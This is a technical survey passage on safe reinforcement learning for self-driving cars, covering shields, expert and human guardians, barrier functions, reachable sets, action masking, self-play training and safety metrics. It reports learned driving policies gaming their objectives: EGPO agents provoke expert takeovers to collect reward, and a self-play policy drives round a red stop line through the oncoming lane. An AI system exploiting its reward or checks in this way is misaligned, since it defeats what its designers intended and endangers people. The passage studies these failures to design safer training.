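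When a shield replaces the agent's action, the learning algorithm can credit the result to either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the agent is 40 m from a stopped vehicle and proposes keeping its speed, but the shield brakes and the car stops safely. If the algorithm credits the proposed action, the agent learns that driving straight at a stopped vehicle leads to a safe stop. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, because many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and therefore receive the same reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting the executed action, because it produced the outcome. The agent's estimates for braking are then correct, but it learns nothing about keeping its speed and may still rate that action highly.

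Whether to credit the action the agent proposed or the one actually executed depends on whether the shield is permanent. If it is, crediting the proposed action does no harm, because the shield will always correct that action in the same way. If the shield will be removed, the agent should learn from the executed action and also receive a penalty for the blocked one.

### Shielded driving in CARLA

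Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested shielding in CARLA. The car followed traffic along a single lane. It couldn't steer, but every 1.5 seconds it chose from 11 levels of braking and acceleration. One shield predicted the result of each action and blocked it if the car might then be unable to avoid a crash. Another limited how far the action could differ from that of a cautious driver simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and it allowed larger differences when the vehicle in front was further away. Both shields used exact information about the traffic.

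Zoon trained five agents with each method for 1,000 episodes. Neither shield allowed any collisions during training, while the unshielded agents still collided occasionally at the end. Zoon then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. The table shows the results for the predictive shield.

| Training | Shield in testing | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Off | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 m/s |
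| Shield, with each blocked action also recorded as a crash | Off | 0.0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Shield, with a penalty for rating blocked actions highly | Off | 0.0 | 7.0 m/s |
| Shield, with blocked actions ignored | Off | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 m/s |
| Shield, with blocked actions ignored | On | 0.0 | 6.5 m/s |

The last two rows show the same policies with and without the shield. They never crashed with it, but without it they crashed more than five times as often as agents trained without one, although the results varied widely between training runs. By the end of training, the shield was overriding about a third of the shielded agents' actions.

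Recording blocked actions as crashes solved the problem in this task, but the tests were short. At 6 m/s and 30 seconds per episode, the five policies drove at most 90 km in total, so a true rate of one collision every 100 km could easily have gone unnoticed. Zoon also replaced a penalty-method training run that failed numerically, so the figures for that method leave it out.

A shield for continuous steering nearly matched the same record in CARLA. The agent in *ShieldNN* (2020) had three collisions in either 6,000 or 60,000 episodes of training with its shield (the paper gives both figures). The collisions probably happened because the shield used a bicycle model, which doesn't quite match how cars move in CARLA.

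### Expert Guided Policy Optimization

A guardian doesn't need a model of the traffic. It needs an expert who already drives well. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used a trained policy as the expert in MetaDrive. Their method, EGPO, compares each action the agent proposes with what the expert might do:

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a \mid s) \ge \eta \\ a^{E} \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

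Here 𝓔(a | s) is how likely the expert is to choose the agent's action a in state s, and η is a threshold. If the expert would almost never steer straight at the broken-down vehicle, it takes over when the agent tries to. The rule measures disagreement rather than danger, so a safe but unusual action also triggers a takeover. Even so, agents trained with the full method, which uses this rule, succeeded in 85% of tests, compared with 57% for agents trained with a rule that intervened whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road.

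Peng and colleagues also derived a bound on the risk during training. They assume that in every state, the expert's chance of taking an unsafe action is at most ε. The expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less, is then

$$\hat{V} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1 + 1/\eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma K'}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

where K′ is the size of the largest set of actions that the expert would accept in any state. The idea is that the expert gives every accepted action a likelihood of at least η. If many accepted actions were unsafe, the expert would itself often choose unsafe actions, which the assumption rules out. A better expert or a stricter threshold therefore lowers the bound.

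The bound is of little use for judging a particular car. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K′ = 1, it equals 12,000ε, so it falls below one failure only if the expert fails less than once in 12,000 steps. The assumption also covers every state, including those where a crash is unavoidable and even a perfect expert fails. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the likelihood of the agent's action never exceeds 1. With continuous steering, the likelihood can exceed 1 when the agent concentrates on a narrow range of angles. If those angles are accepted but unsafe, the agent can fail far more often than the formula allows.

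When Peng and colleagues replaced their expert with policies that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of tests, safety violations during training increased. This supports the idea that a weaker expert protects the agent less.

### Why takeovers need a price

The agent still collects the reward while the expert is driving. In EGPO's version of MetaDrive, a completed drive on the blocked lane earns roughly 320 points. An untrained agent can collect all of them by proposing an unacceptable action at every step, so that the expert does all the driving.

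EGPO prevents this by penalizing takeovers. It counts the steps in which the expert steers, limits them to 20 per episode and enforces the limit with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier. At a penalty of 3 points per step, the agent would lose 450 points for 150 steps of expert driving, more than it earns from the drive. EGPO also lowers the estimated value of the agent's own actions in states where the expert took over, and raises the estimated value of the expert's actions.

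When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent. In tests without the guardian, the agent drove straight toward the edge of the road and never reached its destination. They concluded that it had learned to provoke takeovers. A lack of experience may also have contributed, because the guardian had kept the agent on the road during training and so the agent had no data on what happens when it leaves.

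### EGPO's results on unseen roads

Peng and colleagues trained each agent on 100 generated scenes for about 200,000 steps and tested it on 50 others with the guardian switched off. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Method | Success rate | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 43% | 1.03 |
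| Conservative Q-learning on expert data | 72% | 0.24 |
| Behaviour cloning of the expert | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO matched its expert's success rate with less than half as many safety violations, and had almost none during training. Behaviour cloning was even safer, but its car averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO. An EGPO agent that received no reward, only the record of takeovers, still succeeded in 79% of tests.

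This comparison leaves out the expert's crashes during its own training. Peng and colleagues trained the expert with Lagrangian PPO, using much larger batches of data and a long training time. EGPO therefore makes the second agent's training safe but not the whole process. Using a human expert avoids the crashes involved in training the first agent.

### How much human effort a guardian takes

Peng and colleagues also tested a human guardian on a single map. After 15,000 training steps, or roughly 50 minutes of driving, the agent succeeded in 90% of tests. Lagrangian SAC reached 94% but needed 185,000 steps. Its total safety cost during training was 452.5, compared with 6.14 under human supervision. An agent trained to imitate 15,000 steps of the human's driving never succeeded.

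Later methods are designed to learn more from each takeover. The HACO agent in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) learned to drive from camera images in 8,000 steps, which took ten minutes. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) trained agents with a human in MetaDrive for 20,000 steps. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle needed 80,000 steps before it completed its route alone. Takeovers became rarer at first, then jumped at around 50,000 steps, when the team added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these figures.

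Researchers usually report how many steps the human steered, both as a count and as a share of all steps. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* reports both. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports a method that needs less intervention than that paper's, though its "expert" in simulation was a trained policy rather than a person. The total number of steps is probably a better measure of effort, because a human guardian has to watch the whole time, ready to take over.

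In the HACO experiments, agents learned more from frequent, short takeovers than from rare, long ones. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports the same pattern.

The penalty for a takeover also needs careful design. When *HAIM-DRL* used a flat penalty of 1 for each takeover, the agent learned to stay where it started. Humans sometimes take over at the wrong moment, so a flat penalty also punishes good driving. HACO and HAIM-DRL instead penalize the agent less when its proposed action is close to the human's.

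### What happens when the protection is removed

Agents trained with a shield can also fail without it in tasks other than driving. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots with a safety filter, which corrects unsafe actions as a shield does. Policies trained using SAC and the filter collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed.

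Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. SAC overestimates the value of unsafe actions because the filter blocks them before their consequences occur. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so they never practise recovering from one. On the blocked lane, an agent trained with a zero-risk shield would never be 30 m from the vehicle at 20 m/s, so it would have no experience of that situation if it got there after the shield was removed. Penalising blocked actions doesn't provide that experience.

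To address both problems, they have the policy learn only from executed actions and also train it to copy what the filter would do in invented near-collision states. No robot has to enter these states, so training stays free of collisions. When tested without the filter, policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, while policies that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

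A simpler approach is to reward the agent for keeping away from danger while the filter is on. *CBF-RL* (2025) used this to train a humanoid robot that climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. But when Gadipudi and colleagues tried the method on their robots, a single robot collided in up to 4% of episodes without the filter, and a team of three did so in up to 67%.

The design of the shield can also affect how an agent learns to drive. In a lane-keeping task in *Safety through Permissibility* (2024), one shielded agent drove riskily, apparently because it relied on the shield to correct it. The paper proposes a shield that blocks only actions that are both unsafe and certain to earn less reward than the best policy, such as steering towards the edge of the road. An agent with this shield learned good lane keeping in fewer episodes than an unshielded one.

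Designers can also keep the shield permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues for using it throughout training, so that the agent learns in the same system it will later operate in. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), agents trained this way learned tactics that avoided unnecessary corrections.

### When a permanent filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a permanent filter need not limit how well an agent can perform, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. The paper requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. A perfect filter keeps the car within the largest set of states from which a policy can stay safe forever, and never changes an action that would have kept it there.

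With such a filter, training is safe whatever the agent proposes, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter. The best policy learned this way gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails, provided it runs through the same filter. This is because the filter can output every safe action and no others, so the agent can reproduce any safe policy while always acting safely.

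This result is consistent with the 98% collision rate. The theorem covers only the policy and filter together, and a policy that is optimal with the filter can still propose dangerous actions that the filter corrects.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks every unsafe action | A learned filter makes mistakes |
| The filter leaves every safe action alone | A filter that never allows lane changes leaves the car stuck behind the broken-down vehicle |
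| Every episode starts in a safe state | The car starts at 20 m/s, 20 m from the vehicle |
| The traffic's behaviour doesn't change over time | Adversarial traffic such as CAT's adapts as the agent learns |
| The same filter stays on after training | The designer removes or replaces it |

On the grid, a zero-risk shield still lets the car change lanes at 60 m, because a failed attempt leaves room to brake. If every lane change carried even a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, a perfect filter would keep the car behind the vehicle ahead forever, as strict priority for safety would. The theorem would still hold, because it makes its comparison with the best policy that never fails, and that policy would never change lanes either.

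Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated two-wheeled robot in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the robot could still stay safe, which reduced safety violations but didn't eliminate them. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the simulated robot ended up in a state known to be safe. With this filter, the robot had no violations in any of five training runs on either task. With either filter, the robot earned at least as much reward as without one.

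The simulating filter worked because a robot that has stopped among fixed obstacles is safe, but another driver can run into a car that has stopped in a traffic lane. The filter also has to simulate accurately what happens next, which is much harder when other drivers are involved. According to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a filter keeps correcting actions outside the conditions it was designed for, but its guarantee no longer applies there.

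## Moving from small grids to continuous roads, speeds and steering

The grid shield for the blocked lane is a small table, because it tracks one car's distance and speed in coarse steps. Other traffic makes such a table impossible. Suppose the shield tracks three vehicles, each with four variables: its position along the road, its position across it, its speed and its heading. If the designer cuts each of the 12 variables into 20 steps, the number of states is

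$$20^{12} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{15}$$

At one byte per state, the table would fill about 4,000 one-terabyte drives. Rieder and colleagues' laptop computed 232,216 shield entries in about 50 seconds, and at that rate it would take 28,000 years to compute this table. The steps are also too coarse, since 20 steps along a 300 m road are 15 m each. Halving every step size makes the table 4,096 times larger, and adding a fourth vehicle makes it 160,000 times larger.

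### Danger that starts long before contact

A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. From 20 m/s at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m and 2.5 seconds, or 25 decisions at ten per second. Suppose the agent is travelling at 20 m/s, 24 m from the broken-down vehicle, with no room to change lanes. Even if it brakes at the full 8 m/s², it hits the vehicle 20 decisions later at 4 m/s. The collision was already unavoidable two seconds before contact, while the collision cost was still 0.

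A safety check therefore has to establish that the car can stay safe from its next state onwards. Control engineers call a set of states "control invariant" if, from every state in it, at least one action keeps the car inside. For a car that can only brake behind a stationary vehicle d metres ahead, one such set is

$$v^2 \le 16\,d$$

The set is harder to write down when there is steering and moving traffic. Krasowski and colleagues searched for methods that guarantee safety both in training and in use. Of the 620 papers they found, 47 qualified, and 18 of those dealt with driving. Most of these methods replace the table with reachable sets, barrier functions or predictive control. A fourth approach is to learn a model of how the car moves and track the model's uncertainty.

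### Reachable sets of other vehicles

A reachable set contains every position a vehicle could occupy at a given future moment. The program computes this set from the vehicle's measured position and speed, allowing for measurement error, and from assumed limits on how hard the driver can brake, accelerate and steer. It permits an action only if the agent's reachable set does not overlap any other vehicle's and the agent can still stay safe afterwards.

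Suppose a car in the free lane is travelling at 15 m/s, and its driver can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The car will have covered between 11 and 16.5 m after one second, 14 and 36 m after two, and 14 and 58.5 m after three. If the driver might also change lanes, the positions the car could reach soon cover the whole road, and the agent can never pass anything. So designers usually assume that other drivers obey some traffic rules, and they guarantee only that the agent won't cause a collision.

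Computing time depends on how exactly the program describes the sets. With simple shapes such as boxes and zonotopes (many-sided shapes made by stretching and shearing boxes), it grows polynomially with the number of variables. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can handle sets of any shape, but its computing time grows exponentially. Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible beyond four variables, and the three-vehicle example has 12.

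### Control barrier functions

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The shield permits an action only if h doesn't fall too fast:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\kappa h$$

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the car never crosses the edge. (Krasowski and colleagues print a more general condition without the minus sign, which would not let h fall at all and is probably a slip.)

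For the blocked lane, the invariant set above suggests h = d − v²/16. Distance alone would not work as a barrier, because braking doesn't change the distance immediately, only the speed. Working out ḣ for an acceleration a gives

$$a \le 8\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With κ set to 1 per second and the car at 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the vehicle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
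|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 30 | +4 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

The car starts braking gently well before it must brake hard. A larger κ makes the shield intervene later and more sharply. The condition assumes continuous control, so a program that decides only ten times a second needs extra margin.

When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding the barrier function h is harder. Krasowski and colleagues note that this is difficult when obstacles move, and that constructing a barrier function automatically can take time exponential in the number of variables.

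### Predictive control with a fallback

A predictive controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again. To make this safe, the designer requires every plan to end in a control invariant set, such as the set of states where the car is stopped behind the obstacle. If the controller can't find such a plan, the car continues with the previous one, which ends safely.

Suppose the agent is 28 m from the broken-down vehicle at 20 m/s and proposes keeping its speed. After one decision it would have 26 m left and need 25 m to stop, so the planner allows the action and stores "then brake" as the fallback. If the agent proposes the same action again, it would have 24 m left, which is too little to stop. The planner rejects the action, and the car brakes as planned and stops 1 m from the vehicle.

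This works because the broken-down vehicle does not move. In moving traffic, the set of safe end states changes with time, and Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to account for this while keeping the guarantee. They add that, for high-speed systems, the version that allows for disturbances is often limited to linear equations of motion.

Many driving planners use predictive control without an enforced fallback, and those can crash often. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, tested one on a three-lane road in highway-env. Their planner simplifies the problem around its previous plan, so it finds only solutions close to that plan and can overlook a better manoeuvre. They therefore trained a policy with constrained reinforcement learning to suggest a different starting plan, which the planner then refined. Over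 1,000 episodes per method, these shares ended in a collision or off the road:

| Method | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Predictive control alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Both combined | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The combination helped, but it still failed in more than a fifth of episodes. The planner treats its collision constraints as soft, so it can violate them at a penalty when it finds no other solution. This keeps the optimisation solvable but removes the guarantee that the constraints will hold.

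### Learning the dynamics and their uncertainty

The methods so far need equations for how the car moves. A Gaussian process, by contrast, learns them from data. It is a statistical model whose predictions each come with a mean and a spread, and the spread widens where data are scarce. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, builds a shield from one:

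1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The model predicts what happens if the car takes that action and then hands over to a simple backup controller for a fixed number of steps. At each step it gives a region that should contain the car with a chosen probability.
3. The shield permits the action if every region is safe and the last one lies inside the backup controller's invariant set.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

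The designer still has to supply the backup controller and its invariant set. The proof also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that its errors roughly follow a bell curve.

If each check allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 99%. An hour's driving at ten decisions a second has 36,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 64%. The designer can lower the allowed failure probability without extra computation, which is the main advantage over checking by repeated simulation. By the formula Goodall quotes, simulation would need about 460,000 samples per check for 99% confidence at 10⁻⁵. The paper gives 46,000, which is the figure for 10⁻⁴.

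In two simple road tasks, an agent had to reach a target without exceeding a speed limit. By the end of training, the agent was always safe with the shield. Its probability of being safe in the two tasks was 97.4% and 96.9% with CPO, and 0% and 7.3% with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. All three methods earned nearly the same reward. A limit on average speeding can still allow a little speeding in every episode, which may explain why PPO was so rarely safe.

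The shield allowed violations early in training, before the model had enough data. In an 11-variable hopping task, it overrode the agent at every step, so the perfect safety record was due entirely to the backup controller. Other traffic is also a problem, because the method handles moving obstacles only if the designer already knows how they move.

The four methods ask for different knowledge in exchange for their guarantees:

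| Method | What the designer must know | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Limits on every vehicle's movement and on measurement error | No collision while everyone stays within those limits | Polynomial in the number of variables for simple shapes, exponential for Hamilton–Jacobi analysis |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid h | The car never leaves the safe set | Fast at each decision, but finding h can be exponential |
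| Predictive control with fallback | Equations of motion, the size of disturbances and a safe end state | A safe plan always remains if one exists at the start | An optimisation over the whole plan at every decision |
| Gaussian-process shield | A backup controller and its invariant set | Safety with a chosen probability, once the model is accurate | Linear in the number of recovery steps, but demanding above about 20 variables |

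### Projecting an action or narrowing the range

When steering and acceleration are continuous, a shield can't list every action and remove the unsafe ones. Continuous masking instead rescales the agent's whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range. The main alternative, projection, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

Suppose the car can accelerate at anything from −8 to +4 m/s², but at 35 m from the obstacle the barrier function permits only −8 to −4. Under projection, proposals of +4, 0 and −3 all become −4. If the policy currently proposes values around +2, every variation it tries has the same result, so the reward provides no signal for improving the policy. Masking turns proposals of +4, −2 and −8 into −4, −6 and −8, so different proposals still have different results and the agent can learn which is best. The drawback is that the same proposal produces different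 accelerations in different states.

Subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the signal under projection, because a proposal of +4 then scores worse than one of −3. On the drone task in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, projection did significantly worse than replacement without a penalty. Both methods reached their highest reward and needed the fewest corrections with a simple constant penalty.

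Assigning the reward to the executed action instead of the proposed one helped when unsafe actions were projected but hurt when they were replaced, especially with PPO. PPO's updates rely on data from its current policy, and a replacement action can be one that the policy would almost never choose.

Projection also puts the car on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves very few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors can then leave the optimiser with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

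Their own continuous mask could handle only box-shaped safe ranges, and it gave mixed results on the drone. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to other convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents or gaps. They tried three versions:

- The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre of the safe set, in proportion to the room available in that direction. PPO's update formula stays the same.
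- The generator mask describes the safe set as a zonotope. The agent picks a point in a simple box, and a matrix maps that point into the zonotope.
- The distributional mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and samples from what remains.

They compared the masks with plain PPO and with random safe replacements, with ten training runs for each method. The table gives the average total reward, so higher is better.

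| Method | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions permitted | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

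The obstacle task is the closest to driving, and masking clearly beat replacement there. The two were about equal on the drones, so the earlier benchmark's results probably favored replacement partly because its mask was crude. The walking robot's limit concerned power use rather than safety. On that task, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long to compute as plain PPO, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower, so Stolz and colleagues left it out. They did not test projection or any driving task.

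Driving also violates the assumption that the safe set is convex. If the car is too close to an obstacle to brake in time, it may be able to swerve left or right but not continue straight. The safe steering angles then form two separate ranges, and these masks can use only one of them.

### Rare collisions and wrong traffic models

Constrained training without a shield depends on a cost critic, which learns about collisions from very few examples. Suppose a risky gap leads to a crash once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that tries it 500 times has a 61% chance of never crashing, in which case its critic gets no data showing that the gap is dangerous. This missing data adds to the underestimation of cost that Li, Kooij and Spaan tried to correct.

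The signal is also sparse. If one step in 100,000 is a collision, only about one in 390 mini-batches of 256 steps contains a collision.

A denser cost gives the critic more to learn from. Fischer and colleagues replaced the collision cost with one based on a safety index, which rises as another vehicle gets closer or approaches faster:

$$\phi = (\sigma + d_{\min})^n - d^{\,n} - k\dot{d}$$

Here d is the distance to the other vehicle, ḋ is its rate of change, and the other symbols are settings. A positive φ means danger, and the agent receives a cost when φ does not fall. If σ + d_min is 5 m, n is 1 and k is 2 seconds, φ becomes positive when a car closing at 20 m/s is 45 m away, about 22 decisions before contact.

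By the end of training, the constrained policy's failure rate was less than half that of plain PPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the index, because the constrained agent also had a Lagrange multiplier that varied with the state. The index can also be wrong. If the designer sets k too low, it will flag the danger too late.

Explicit guarantees avoid the critic's errors but depend on the traffic model. In the reachable-set example, a driver who accelerates at 5 m/s² instead of the assumed 3 m/s² is 4 m beyond the set after two seconds. Engineers can check a model only against the behaviour they have recorded. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods by Fulton and Platzer that add a second monitor, which compares each observed movement with the model. This can reveal that the model is wrong, though perhaps too late to avoid a collision.

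### Scale as a rival answer

Another response is to give the agent so much practice that it meets rare events many times. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. In self-play, copies of the same policy control every road user, so the traffic improves along with the agent. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The researchers estimate a cost of under $5 per million km, which puts the whole run below $8,000.

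The policy trained without human driving data on eight artificial maps, with random distortions and up to 150 road users in each world. The reward function gave credit for reaching goals and penalized collisions, poor lane position, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movement. Collisions had no separate cost budget.

Each simulated driver received its own random weights for these terms. It had access to its own weights but not the other drivers', so it had to handle cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who drove against the traffic. The training program also discarded up to 80% of the steps, keeping those from which the policy could learn most, so unusual situations had more influence on training.

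The same policy beat the best specialised drivers on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of these benchmarks. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, or 0.42%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest to the benchmark's own cars, for example when one swerved into the agent, or to scenarios that began with a collision. In nuPlan the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they considered none of them its fault.

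The policy's reported distance between incidents in simulation is more than 3 million km. That test used self-play, so the other drivers were copies of the policy, and the average speed was only about 20 km/h. The result is therefore weak evidence of how safely the policy would drive among people.

The variety of roads an agent trains on matters, as well as the distance it drives. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, agents trained by self-play on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests with reactive traffic. The rate fell to 28.9% with 100 maps, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000, but was 3.8% with 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the 100-map training reduced the rate to 16.8%, a smaller improvement than increasing the number of maps to 1,000.

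### What self-play shows about constraints

GIGAFLOW shows that an agent can become a good simulated driver with fixed penalties and no cost budget. Jaeger and colleagues' simple reward, which also worked best with far more data, supports this. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a later attempt to follow GIGAFLOW, had more trouble. It trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to use them. More driving did not guarantee fewer collisions. One policy drove for 630 simulated years and collided in 4.32% of Waymax tests, while the other, which used a Transformer network, drove for only 57 years and collided in 2.20%.

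One of the Tartu results counts against relying on penalties alone to prevent accidents. Each simulated driver had a random penalty for hitting the edge of the road. Drivers with very low penalties hit it more often, but above a quarter of the maximum, a higher penalty made no difference. The remaining accidents were probably mistakes rather than risks taken for the reward. A Lagrange multiplier also works by raising the penalty, so it might not prevent these accidents, but more practice or a shield could.

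Other failures came from missing or faulty rules. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The Transformer policy learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. More training would only make the policy better at it. A cost budget based on the same line would not count the manoeuvre either, so the designer has to correct the rule.

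The policies also had no explicit reward for giving way. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The policies had learned to avoid collisions without learning who should go first, which is dangerous if a human on the main road expects the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern about self-play and adds a reward for driving the way a model of human driving predicts.

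These experiments don't show that explicit constraints are unnecessary. The benchmarks compared GIGAFLOW with specialised drivers, not with a constrained agent that had the same 1.6 billion km of practice. A fixed penalty also doesn't let the designer choose a collision rate in advance. The policy had to crash freely while it learned, which is only possible in a simulator.

Large-scale training can also be combined with explicit safety checks. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its planner partly through self-play. The planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck commits to one. If that layer rarely rejects a path, the planner has learned to propose mostly safe ones, but the truck still needs the check to catch the rest.

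## Measuring safety during training and safety at evaluation

An agent such as GIGAFLOW's can crash freely while it learns and still drive well afterwards. An agent can also satisfy its safety constraint during training and violate it once learning stops. Designers therefore have to measure safety separately in training and evaluation. In both, an average can hide the worst drives.

### Harm during training

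The cost rate is the total training cost, summed over every training step, divided by the number of steps. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the reward and cost of the final policy. Their budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025, so the average training episode met the constraint if the cost rate is at or below 0.025.

The choice between total cost and cost rate matters when training runs differ in length. In Peng and colleagues' test with a human guardian, the guarded agent's total cost was 74 times lower than that of Lagrangian SAC, but its cost rate was only six times lower. The rest of the difference arose because the guarded agent needed fewer training steps. If the cars were real, the total would be the better measure, because it includes all the damage done during training. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate because it allows comparisons between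 runs of unequal length, though they concede that a very long run can dilute a bad start and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

Neither measure distinguishes ten brief contacts from one long one. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) therefore divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each training episode by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average the worst of these values separately for each third of training.

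They tried this on Circle2D, a small task in which an agent earns reward for approaching the centre of a circle that it must not enter. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC (a version of SAC that limits the average of the worst costs) both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, the measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted half an episode. The measure can also mislead if read alone. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, an algorithm related to PPO, scored well late in training because it had learned to cross the forbidden area by the shortest path.

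### Harm after training

The usual safety measure for a finished policy is its mean evaluation cost. The share of episodes over budget and the share far over it show how the cost is spread across episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* sets "far over" at more than four times the budget, which is a cost above 100 when the budget is 25.

| Cost of the 100 drives | Mean cost | Share over 25 | Share over 100 | Mean of the worst ten |
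|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 250 | 25 | 10% | 10% | 250 |
| 50 cost 0, 50 cost 50 | 25 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| All cost 25 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 25 |

All three policies meet the constraint exactly. With the first, one drive in ten goes far over budget. Ranking the policies by the share of drives over budget would put the first above the second, which exceeds the budget five times as often but never by much. A Lagrange multiplier can't distinguish between the three policies, because it responds only to the mean.

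Small tests make the first policy look better than it is. If each drive has a 10% chance of costing 250, the measured mean over 100 drives is within budget about 58% of the time. Over 20 drives, it is within budget 68% of the time, and one in eight of these shorter tests contains no drive that costs 250. *BCPPO* (2026) reports the mean cost of the worst 5% of drives, but it tests each policy on only 20 drives, so that figure is the cost of a single drive.

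Standard algorithms can produce policies that stay within the cost budget on average but far exceed it in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a budget of 25, using 100 episodes per trained policy. On a task with goals scattered among hazards, CPO had a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, while the methods with the highest rewards earned about 25 at mean costs of around 50. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost at least four times the budget.

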